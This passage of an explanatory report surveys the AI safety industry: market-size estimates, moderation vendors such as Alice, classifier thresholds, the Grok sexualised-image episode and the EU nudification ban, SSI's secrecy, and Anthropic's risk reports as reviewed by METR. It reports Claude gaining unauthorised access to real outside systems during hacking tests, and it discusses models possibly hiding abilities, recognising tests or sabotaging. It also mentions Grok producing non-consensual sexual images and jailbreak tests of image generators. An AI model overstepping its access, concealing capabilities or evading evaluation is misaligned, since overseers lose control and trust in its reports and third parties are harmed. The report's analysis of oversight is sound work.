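Two of the lower estimates are nearly identical. Global Info Research (2025) values AI-SPM tools at $1,000 million in 2025, growing 6.2% a year, and MarketPublishers' *Global AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM) Market Research Report 2026* (2026) values AI-SPM at $1,015 million, growing 6.5% a year. But Global Info Research defines the tools as software that uses AI to improve a company's security in general, while the other report describes protection against the risks of AI components. Markets that different are unlikely to match so closely in size and growth, so the definitions probably had little influence on the numbers. Even $1 billion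 is more than Gartner's entire "other" line for 2025, which works out at about $744 million. Readers can't easily check the methods, because publishers announce the totals for free but sell the details. Global Info Research charges $3,480 for a single-user copy.

Confusion between protecting AI and using AI for protection affects much larger sums. Gartner counts the two separately. It expects companies to spend about $49 billion in 2026 on "AI-amplified security", meaning ordinary security products with AI built in, which is 17 times as much as it expects them to spend on securing AI. Stratistics MRC's *AI Security Market Forecasts to 2034* puts the "AI security" market at $24.6 billion in 2026, but defines it as software that uses AI to find threats such as malware and phishing. GII's *AI Security Platforms Market Summary* gives a figure of $13.2 billion for 2025. Gartner uses "AI security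 platform" for products that protect AI, but the summary attributes demand partly to "AI-enabled security monitoring", so its figure probably includes both kinds of product. A vendor that protects chatbots could quote any of these numbers to investors as the size of the "AI security" market, though most of the money in the larger ones isn't spent on protecting AI.

### What the figures can be used for

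Market estimates are most useful within a single forecast, where the category's edges stay the same. A start-up choosing between gateways and usage control can reasonably compare their estimates of $251 million and $433 million, and a bank can see which kinds of product other companies are buying. Readers can also compare successive editions if the definitions have not changed. Gartner warned readers not to compare its December 2025 forecast of AI spending with its earlier ones, because it had widened the scope.

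Ratios between categories need more care. Software Strategies Blog calculates that in 2030 companies will spend about $66 on software with AI agents for every $1 they spend on securing AI, and treats this as a sign of dangerous exposure. It may be, but some protection is built into the agent software or a cloud-security platform, so spending on it is counted under other headings. If agent makers included better safeguards at no extra charge, customers would be safer even though the ratio would look worse.

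Spending is a poor measure of harm prevented. Gartner attributes part of the market's growth to new vulnerabilities and to attacks through third-party software, so spending can rise because companies are in more danger. It can also fall because competition has made the same protection cheaper.

None of these figures measures spending on alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The segment names make this fairly clear. Gartner's segments are application security, usage control, governance platforms and gateways. MarketsandMarkets divides AI TRiSM into uses such as "security & runtime control" and "monitoring & response", and AI governance into functions such as "risk & compliance" and "monitoring & auditing". Another of its governance functions, "ethics & responsible AI", is also a feature of software that companies buy to manage their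 AI, though its name sounds closer to alignment.

Gartner's unexplained line is unlikely to include alignment research, because it too counts what customers spend on software. Spending on alignment research goes mostly to salaries and computing time at AI developers, universities and non-profit organisations, and hardly anyone buys the research as a product. If a vendor built a monitor for AI agents on published research, only the sales of the monitor would count towards Gartner's total for 2026. Adding the money that investors put into frontier labs would not give a measure of alignment spending either, since much of it pays for making models more capable.

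## Content moderation vendors and AI safety

Trust and safety is the industry's name for content moderation and the prevention of abuse on online services. For most of its history, it dealt with what people post, such as videos and comments. Software or human moderators compare these posts with the platform's rules, and the platform removes those that break them. Some moderation vendors now also offer to check the text and images that chatbots and image generators produce, and they sell that work as AI safety.

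### What the UK government counted as "safety tech"

The UK government tried to define this industry before chatbots became popular. Its report *Safer technology, safer users* (2020) counted 70 dedicated companies with estimated revenue of £226 million in 2019. A company qualified if it developed technology "to facilitate safer online experiences, and protect users from harmful content, contact or conduct". Contact here means harmful dealings with other users, and conduct means a person's own risky behaviour online.

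The researchers distinguished these companies from cyber security firms, which mainly protect data and systems rather than people. This resembles the difference between AI safety and AI security, but the dangers in the study came mostly from people such as groomers, bullies and extremists, and AI was mainly a tool for finding what they had posted.

The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026), the sixth annual review, counts 145 companies with combined revenue of £704 million in 2024 and about 3,900 employees. The largest group, with 37 companies, provides moderation and monitoring for platforms. The others protect users' own devices (22), counter disinformation (21), check ages (18), give professional advice (17), find illegal material such as child abuse images (16) or filter networks (14). The 2020 study suggested that revenue could pass £1 billion by the mid-2020s, but the latest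 projection is 2027.

As with Gartner's markets, the total depends on what is included. The count leaves out antivirus software, charities, and large technology companies that make their own moderation tools, including Microsoft and Amazon. It also leaves out platforms' spending on their own moderation. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety worldwide in 2024, more than twice the revenue of the whole British sector.

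The 2026 review has no separate category for checking AI models, but it mentions that some companies now assess the safety of language models. It names ActiveFence and Spectrum Labs as vendors that have started to review what chatbots write. This work still falls within the sector, because the sector's definition covers harmful content whether a person or a machine produced it.

### From ActiveFence to Alice

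ActiveFence, founded in 2018, has offices in New York and Tel Aviv. When it announced $100 million of funding, it called itself "the leader in online integrity" and did not mention AI models as a source of harm (ActiveFence, 2021). It scanned more than three million sources of "malicious chatter" for signs of terrorism, child abuse, fraud and disinformation, so that platforms could act before the material reached them. Its customers were the trust and safety teams of social networks, streaming services, games and online marketplaces.

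A later menu on the same website, from about 2024, added guardrails for generative AI and tests to make models "safe, reliable, and compliant". It also listed protection for a customer's "brand integrity".

In January 2026 the company renamed itself Alice. *Why We Became Alice* (Bar, 2026), a post on its site, describes the company's earlier work as "Human vs. Human", protecting people from what other people created and shared. Bar argues that people can now manipulate AI to harm others, and that models can reproduce abuse from their training data. Alice sells three main products to address these risks. WonderBuild tests models and agents before launch, WonderFence checks conversations as they happen, and WonderCheck looks for changes in behaviour afterwards. All three draw on a collection of real online threats that the company began building in its moderation years.

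That collection gives a moderation company a good reason to enter the field. A vendor that has spent years learning the coded terms extremists use can test whether a chatbot recognizes and responds to them, a test that a developer's own staff might not think to run.

Noam Schwartz, the chief executive, also cited growing revenue when he explained the new name to Calcalist, which reported that the company had raised $140 million in total. Alice now describes itself as an "enterprise AI security, safety, and trust company" and says its technology and team have not changed. The New York Stock Exchange shortened this description to "AI Safety Platform" in the title of an interview, *AI Safety Platform ActiveFence Kicks Off 2026 with Rebrand to Alice* (2026). The longer description is more accurate, because Alice also defends models against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which is security work.

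Alice claimed in its launch publicity, repeated in TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026), that it has protected seven of the ten largest foundation models. This figure describes its customer base and doesn't show how much harm it prevented. In November 2026 Alice published something closer to evidence, a test of 14 image generators with 1,510 prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Half of the outputs were unsafe. Some models refused most requests but still produced unsafe images when they complied, so a high refusal rate could be misleading. Because Alice sells safeguards, it has an interest in alarming results. The test also measures the size of the problem rather than how much Alice's products reduce it.

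### How a moderation classifier works on a chatbot

The basic tool for checking conversations is a classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories. Its developers have to start with a taxonomy, a list of hazards and their definitions.

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a widely used list. Its first version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), named 13 hazards and tested for seven of them. The next, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has 12:

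- violent crime
- crime that involves no violence
- sexual offences
- sexual abuse of children
- weapons that kill indiscriminately
- suicide or self-harm
- hatred of particular groups
- defamation
- breaches of privacy
- misuse of intellectual property
- sexually explicit material
- specialised advice on elections, money, health or law

MLCommons also changed the benchmark's title from "AI Safety" to "AI Risk and Reliability", although Ghosh and colleagues still call it an AI safety benchmark in the text. A social network's moderators would recognise most of the 12 hazards from their own rules, but none of the hazards covers a model that deceives its developers or resists correction.

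AILuminate is a test for chatbots, but developers also use its taxonomy to build filters. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories. Some hazards, including child sexual abuse and weapons, had too little public training data to form their own categories. The classifier therefore combines weapons and violence into a physical harm category, so the category alone would not distinguish a threat to punch a neighbour from a question about nerve gas.

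For each category, the classifier gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is higher the more closely the text resembles harmful examples from training. The company chooses a threshold, and the software blocks anything that scores at or above it.

On a chatbot, the software can check both the user's message and the model's draft answer. Suppose a customer of a bank that has set its threshold at 0.8 asks the chatbot how to get his grandmother to approve a transfer without asking questions. He may be a fraudster or a tired carer, and his message scores 0.71 for non-violent crime, so it passes. If the chatbot then drafts a script for rushing her through the approval, the draft might score 0.93 and the customer would see a refusal instead, while a draft explaining how to arrange a power of attorney might score 0.05 and reach him unchanged.

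Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. In a simplified, hypothetical case that covers only the check on incoming messages, the chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 200 ask for something harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 120 | 20 | 80% |
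| 0.80 | 140 | 60 | 200 | 41% |
| 0.50 | 180 | 20 | 1,996 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks about 1,800 more harmless ones, or about 45 for each additional harmful request stopped. At 0.50, the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of harmless requests, but more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common.

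Whether 45 is too many depends on the hazard. A company might accept that many for instructions on making nerve gas but not for mild insults, so a separate threshold for each category makes sense. Developers sometimes make part of this choice for the company, as with the seven-category classifier, which always gives child sexual abuse material the highest severity.

The two mistakes also affect different people. The bank will hear about false alarms, because blocked customers complain or leave. A missed request may harm the grandmother, who has no way of knowing that a chatbot helped her grandson. Without a law or a scandal, the bank has a reason to set the threshold higher than she would want.

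A user can defeat the filter at any threshold by splitting a request into parts. A fraudster could ask for the script one sentence at a time, and no single message or answer would look harmful. Ghosh and colleagues test only one prompt and one response at a time, and acknowledge that this leaves out hazards that emerge over a longer conversation. They also warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". A good grade on their benchmark is useful evidence of how a system handles direct requests, but much weaker evidence of how it handles requests spread over many messages.

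### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. They had it put women in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions. Moderators had long dealt with abusive pictures that users made elsewhere and uploaded, but Grok was built into X and could make the pictures and post them there in one step.

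There are two main estimates of the scale. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated conservatively that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion implies about three million sexualised images in all, of which an estimated 23,000 showed children.

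The second estimate is higher partly because it covers more days and includes men and children. It also defines "sexualised" broadly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the organisation counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Some of the three million may therefore be fairly innocent, but even the lower estimate works out at about 200,000 images of women a day.

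People who write hazard taxonomies already knew of this harm. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which bases its categories on MLCommons' work, lists "intimate image-based abuse" as an example of sex-related crime. A filter could have checked each request and each finished image before Grok posted it. Alice's test suggests that many unsafe images would still have got through, but even an imperfect filter could have reduced their number. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents, restrictions came only after a public outcry.

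### The EU's ban on nudification

The European Union responded by banning AI systems that make such images. It added the ban to the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026), "we cannot enforce human behaviour here. So, we are going against the technology itself."

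The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from offering a system in the EU if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that offers a general image generator also breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those who use a system break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

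The law allows developers to build models capable of producing these images. It suggests safeguards such as prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering, which are the kinds of tools that moderation vendors sell. It also lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which change the model itself. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, so a filter that fails whenever a user rephrases a request may not be enough. Companies have a strong reason to buy or build better safeguards because they can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

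Yet the ban probably doesn't cover many of the images that led to it. For adults, it applies to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and it expressly excludes partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts. One of the Grok images that caused outrage showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. A company's classifier might let that picture through if it used the EU's definition, but would block it, along with ordinary holiday photographs, if it used the Center for Countering Digital Hate's.

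Filters also help only when the provider wants to prevent the images. The provider of an undressing app will not buy one, so authorities have to remove the app from the market. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce it. The European Commission first asked the distributors Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

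### The argument over calling this AI safety

The women in the Grok images suffered harm from an AI system that many of them had never used. Work that aims to prevent such harm is AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. It also protects people who don't use the system, whom the other commercial tools often leave out.

Classifiers also fall within the narrow sense of AI safety, because frontier labs use them to prevent catastrophic misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers that check conversations in real time and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They work the same way as hate speech classifiers, with a defined hazard, a score and a threshold. However, the potential harm is much greater, and labs can't rely on public training data, which is too scarce even for weapons in general. If these classifiers count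 as safety work, excluding a moderation vendor's filter requires a reason other than its technique.

One such reason is that a filter leaves the model's aims unchanged. The model may still produce an abusive image or a dangerous recipe, and the filter only stops the user from seeing it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, similarly contrasts his idea of safety, which he likens to nuclear safety, with "trust and safety".

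This objection is right about what a filter does, but filters can still be useful against a misaligned model. A classifier that recognises instructions for a nerve agent can block them whether the model wrote them because a user tricked it or because of aims it learned in training. The taxonomy is a greater weakness, since the chatbot that promises false refunds does not obviously fall under any of MLCommons' 12 hazards, and an AI agent can do damage without writing anything that a content filter would flag.

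The other objection is that many buyers use moderation to protect their brands. The UK government's 2026 review compiled the customers and partners that safety tech companies name on their websites. Companies that moderate platforms named 30 retailers, 27 banks and finance firms and 22 food and drink companies, but only 12 gaming companies. The review links much of this demand to brand safety, which means keeping a company's name away from offensive material. It also cites vendors' success stories, in which the dating app Hinge cut the cost of acquiring a customer by 19% by moderating toxic comments on its advertisements, and Fulham, a football club, increased engagement by up to 27% by removing spam and hate.

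Filtering abuse benefits the people who would have received it, whatever the buyer's motive. But the motive affects which hazards a company pays to filter and where it sets the thresholds. If a bank's chatbot swears at a customer, a screenshot may spread on social media, though nobody has come to much harm. If the chatbot politely talks her out of a complaint she would have won, she loses money but the bank's reputation doesn't suffer. A bank that buys a filter to protect its brand will make sure it catches swearing, but has less reason to check for bad advice.

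## Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

Most companies that sell AI safety products protect their customers from models that someone else trained. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Anthropic develop models themselves and give safety as a main reason for existing. Anthropic is a frontier lab, meaning that it trains some of the most capable general-purpose models, and it sells them under the name Claude. SSI, founded in 2024, has not sold anything.

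Both companies work on misalignment, which filters, scanners and compliance records mostly don't address. But both also try to make AI more capable, so calling them AI safety companies is contentious for a reason that doesn't apply to a vendor of hate speech filters.

### "Safe" as in nuclear safety

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that outperforms people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. The founders described safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

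In a Bloomberg interview quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". At a minimum, a safe superintelligence should "not harm humanity at a large scale", according to a launch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence*. He also wanted it to be a force for good that operated on certain key values.

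Sutskever's comparison of superintelligence with nuclear power makes sense if one considers how content moderators and reactor designers treat mistakes. A moderation team expects some abusive messages to get through, so it counts them and adjusts a threshold to do better the next week. Reactor designers can't work that way, because a single meltdown is too many. They add containment and backup systems for failures they hope never to see.

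His minimum standard is also very narrow. A system that gave one ethnic group worse loan terms could meet it, because that would not harm humanity at large. This is almost exactly the narrow meaning of AI safety, and it excludes most of what a bank buys under that name.

### Three funding rounds and no product

FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by a forecasting company, traces about $8 billion to three investments.

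| Date | Amount | Valuation of SSI | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks and others |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

Some of these figures are less certain than others. SSI itself announced the first round. For the second, JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* gives a valuation of $30 billion, drawing on The Wall Street Journal. NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" when it announced the third, but did not give an amount. *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* (2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources.

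The leadership changed between the second and third rounds. Gross, the first chief executive, left on 29 June 2025. Sutskever replaced him and Levy became president, according to SSI's *Updates* (2025). Gross went to Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever told staff and investors that SSI was flattered by such interest but would carry on alone.

Sutskever's position on releasing products has softened. In 2024 he told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else until it had a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a "straight shot" would involve a gradual release, and that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", as the Marketing AI Institute quotes him. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on the interview, adds that SSI was considering a product, partly because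 superintelligence might take a long time. Sutskever also expected the system to keep learning after its release.

There is a good safety argument for the change, because people use a model in ways its developers never thought of, and a weak model's failures can warn them about a stronger one while doing little harm. But OpenAI also releases its models gradually, as the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, pointed out. Once SSI has customers, it will face some of the pressure it promised at its founding to keep out. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, from August 2026, reports an estimate that some investors were already pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

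That month one of those investors, Gavin Baker, said that a launch was only days away, but it did not happen. According to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding. FutureSearch put the chance of any release by the end of the year at 5%.

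### What an outsider can check about SSI

An outsider can check who runs SSI, who has invested in it and roughly how much. FutureSearch estimates that SSI has about 50 staff. Nvidia expects its hardware to increase SSI's computing power tenfold. SSI has no users, so an outsider can also be fairly confident that it has not yet harmed any and that criminals are not misusing its models through a public service.

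Outsiders cannot check SSI's central promise that safety will stay ahead of capabilities. They would need a measure of how capable SSI's systems are, a measure of how well SSI can control them, and a rule for what happens if capabilities get ahead of control. SSI has published none of these. According to JNS's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the company discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn and had job candidates lock their phones in a signal-blocking cage before entering the office.

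Nvidia says it invested in SSI after "rare access" to its research, which it describes as a new direction towards a powerful and "robustly aligned" AI. That is some evidence that the research exists and impressed people who understand the subject. But Nvidia makes the computers SSI will run its models on, so it benefits if the research scales, and investors mainly care whether a technology will work and sell. Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention any test of whether SSI's systems are safe.

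The rumours in August show how little the company's name reveals. Experts told Globes that SSI might have found a way for a model to keep learning while it works, but that it was not at all certain the company had made a safer model. Some expected continual learning to improve safety as well. But it would make safety harder to test, because what a model learned after passing a test might change its behaviour. All this was speculation, and outsiders have nothing better to go on because SSI has stayed silent.

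Secrecy can have a safety purpose. If SSI has found a faster route to powerful AI, publishing it would help every competitor, including careless ones. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for safety methods. If SSI knew how to stop a capable model from deceiving its developers, other labs could use the method now on models that millions of people rely on. SSI might reply that it can't describe its safety methods without revealing its capabilities research, since it develops them together.

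SSI could still let independent examiners in under a confidentiality agreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how this might work in early 2026, when it assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). SSI did not take part. It may have had no model powerful enough to be worth examining, but outsiders don't know whether this is so. Sutskever's nuclear comparison works against his company here, because the operators of nuclear plants have to convince an outside regulator that a reactor is safe before they switch it on.

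### Anthropic's legal structure and public record

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It describes itself as an AI safety and research company. It is legally a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

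The public benefit corporation form allows directors to give up profit for safety but does little to make them do so. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the two, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot bring such a suit.

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In 2023, Anthropic said that the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust therefore gives the company some protection from investors who want quick returns, unless nearly all shareholders want them. This protection may have become harder to maintain on 19 November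 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market.

Anthropic's public record on safety is much longer than SSI's. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) assessed whether the company's models might act against people's intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the report the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

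Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument of this type. Two of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that they are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of their behaviour. For the second claim, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce a misaligned model, a study of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. It then argues that its monitoring would probably limit the damage if a model misbehaved anyway. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from those tests.

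The company has also published failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found the fourth case among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude itself review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as serious.

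METR's request for transcripts led to a discovery that METR did not make itself. Anthropic relied on Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour, an obvious weakness in the search that outsiders can point out only because Anthropic explained its method.

### METR's reviews of the risk report

METR published its review of the misalignment part of the August report on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July. They thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its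 methods would detect a higher risk.

They saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. Their review is more independent than a company's own account, but less independent than an inspection by someone who can demand documents and publish without permission.

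If the models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, that assurance expires as they improve, and they are improving quickly. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main estimate, that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. For the public version, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this down.

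A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher, finding that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion.

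Mowshowitz's *AI #193* reports that, around the time of METR's second review, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what Anthropic will do as its models become more dangerous. On the day of the stock market listing, the Financial Times' *AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of market debut* (2026) reported that part of the policy was now active.

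### Resignations, and Bengio's call to leave

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest in September 2026. He told WIRED that "the consensus is that the next year or two is crunch time for humanity" (quoted in Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). He argued that competition could make it harder for developers to put safety first, and called for companies and governments to coordinate. He also warned of human extinction and thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). He later pledged to donate his shares (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), which makes a selfish motive less likely but is not evidence that his forecast is accurate.

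The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree more about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger than about how large it is.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major models, left the company soon afterwards. He said that the companies building AI were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction and that his complaints concern more ordinary failures. Frontier labs therefore draw criticism from people who use "safety" in the broad sense as well as from those who use it in the narrow one.

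In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs.

Whether departures help depends on what the employees worked on. A researcher who makes models more capable, and stays because the company has a reputation for safety, adds to the problem Bengio wants to solve. If enough such people left, the lab would slow down and find it harder to recruit idealists. But the people who write risk reports and search transcripts for bad behaviour also care about safety more than most. METR's October review rested entirely on a document such employees wrote. If they all left, the next report might be worse and outsiders would know less.

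A resignation can also have its effect only once. Coxon's was powerful because he had been an insider, and Mowshowitz credits it with prompting many others to speak up. A fiftieth departure would probably attract less attention, and by then few people inside would be left to object.

### Can a frontier lab be a safety organisation?

The case for doing safety work at a company that builds frontier models starts with access. To learn whether the most capable models deceive people, researchers need to study those models, and they can examine training and internal workings much more closely at the company that made them. Sales of the models pay for the research and computing time. A leading company can also influence laws and set practices that others copy, as Anthropic may have done by publishing its risk reports. And if powerful AI is coming anyway, it seems better for cautious people to help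 build it.

Critics accept much of this but say it omits the downside. To keep up, a frontier lab has to hire talented people and buy enormous amounts of hardware, and doing so gives rivals a reason to hurry. Powerful AI is coming partly because of companies like it, so the lab may be making its own premise come true. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of SSI's launch, *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a commenter had already asked whether there was a disturbing pattern of engineers leaving an AI company to start another that claims to care more about safety, a description that fits both Anthropic and SSI.

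In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over the company's record. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces both sides' lists.

| Calvin's evidence that Anthropic drives the race | Amodei's evidence that it puts safety first |
|---|---|
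| Deals for $500 billion of computing power and a team designing its own chips | Delayed the release of a powerful model, Mythos |
| Heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research | Strict filters against help with biological weapons |
| Dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were low enough | Supported a California AI safety law, SB 53, and controls on chip exports |
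| Drafted a federal bill that would override much state law on AI | Refuses to sell to companies based in China |

Expensive decisions are the most informative items on either list, because a company that used safety only as a brand would avoid them. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions Amodei named were expensive for Anthropic, though he thinks legitimate outside pressures forced some of them. Strict biological filters, for example, are expensive because they sometimes block paying customers with harmless questions.

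Calvin's point about the dropped promise is the most serious for the theory behind the company. According to his list, Anthropic also commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken alone, this is a reason for any lab to race, since OpenAI or Google could say the same. It is an argument for safety only if the leader is willing to pause when a model looks dangerous, even though a rival may catch up. Outsiders could have relied on a binding commitment to pause. Without one, they have to trust Anthropic's management to make the right decision when pausing would hurt the company most.

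Anthropic can reply that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful companies, and that only a rule binding every company would solve the problem. Amodei has asked for such rules. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, sets out what AI legislation should contain and lists steps Anthropic has taken on its own. His call for legislation is hard to dismiss as branding, because a law that slowed the whole industry would slow Anthropic too. The details of any such law still matter, however, and Calvin complained that the draft federal bill would make it harder for governments to block dangerous systems.

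The disagreement depends largely on what would happen without Anthropic. If its customers and researchers would move to OpenAI or Google, its existence adds little speed and some caution. If its models have pushed rivals to release theirs sooner, the extra speed may outweigh the caution. METR's estimate of a doubled rate of progress shows that Anthropic's AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but neither it nor any other evidence settles how fast the industry would be moving if the company had never existed.

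People also disagree about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good to anyone who believes its methods can solve the problem and that doing so mainly takes care and competence. If the problem is much harder, a careful company using the same methods will reach the same failure slightly later or sooner.

Some of the difficulty comes from applying the label to whole organisations, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition sorts research projects by their aim. By that test, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is safety work and its chip design team is not, even if the chips earn money that pays for later searches. Sorting by project avoids having to accept or reject a whole company on its reputation. It also makes it easier to spot one form of safetywashing, in which a company uses good research in one department to present everything else it does as safety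 work. The test doesn't work for SSI, which says it pursues safety and capabilities together, and which has published no projects to sort.

### AI safety funding in 2025, with and without the two companies

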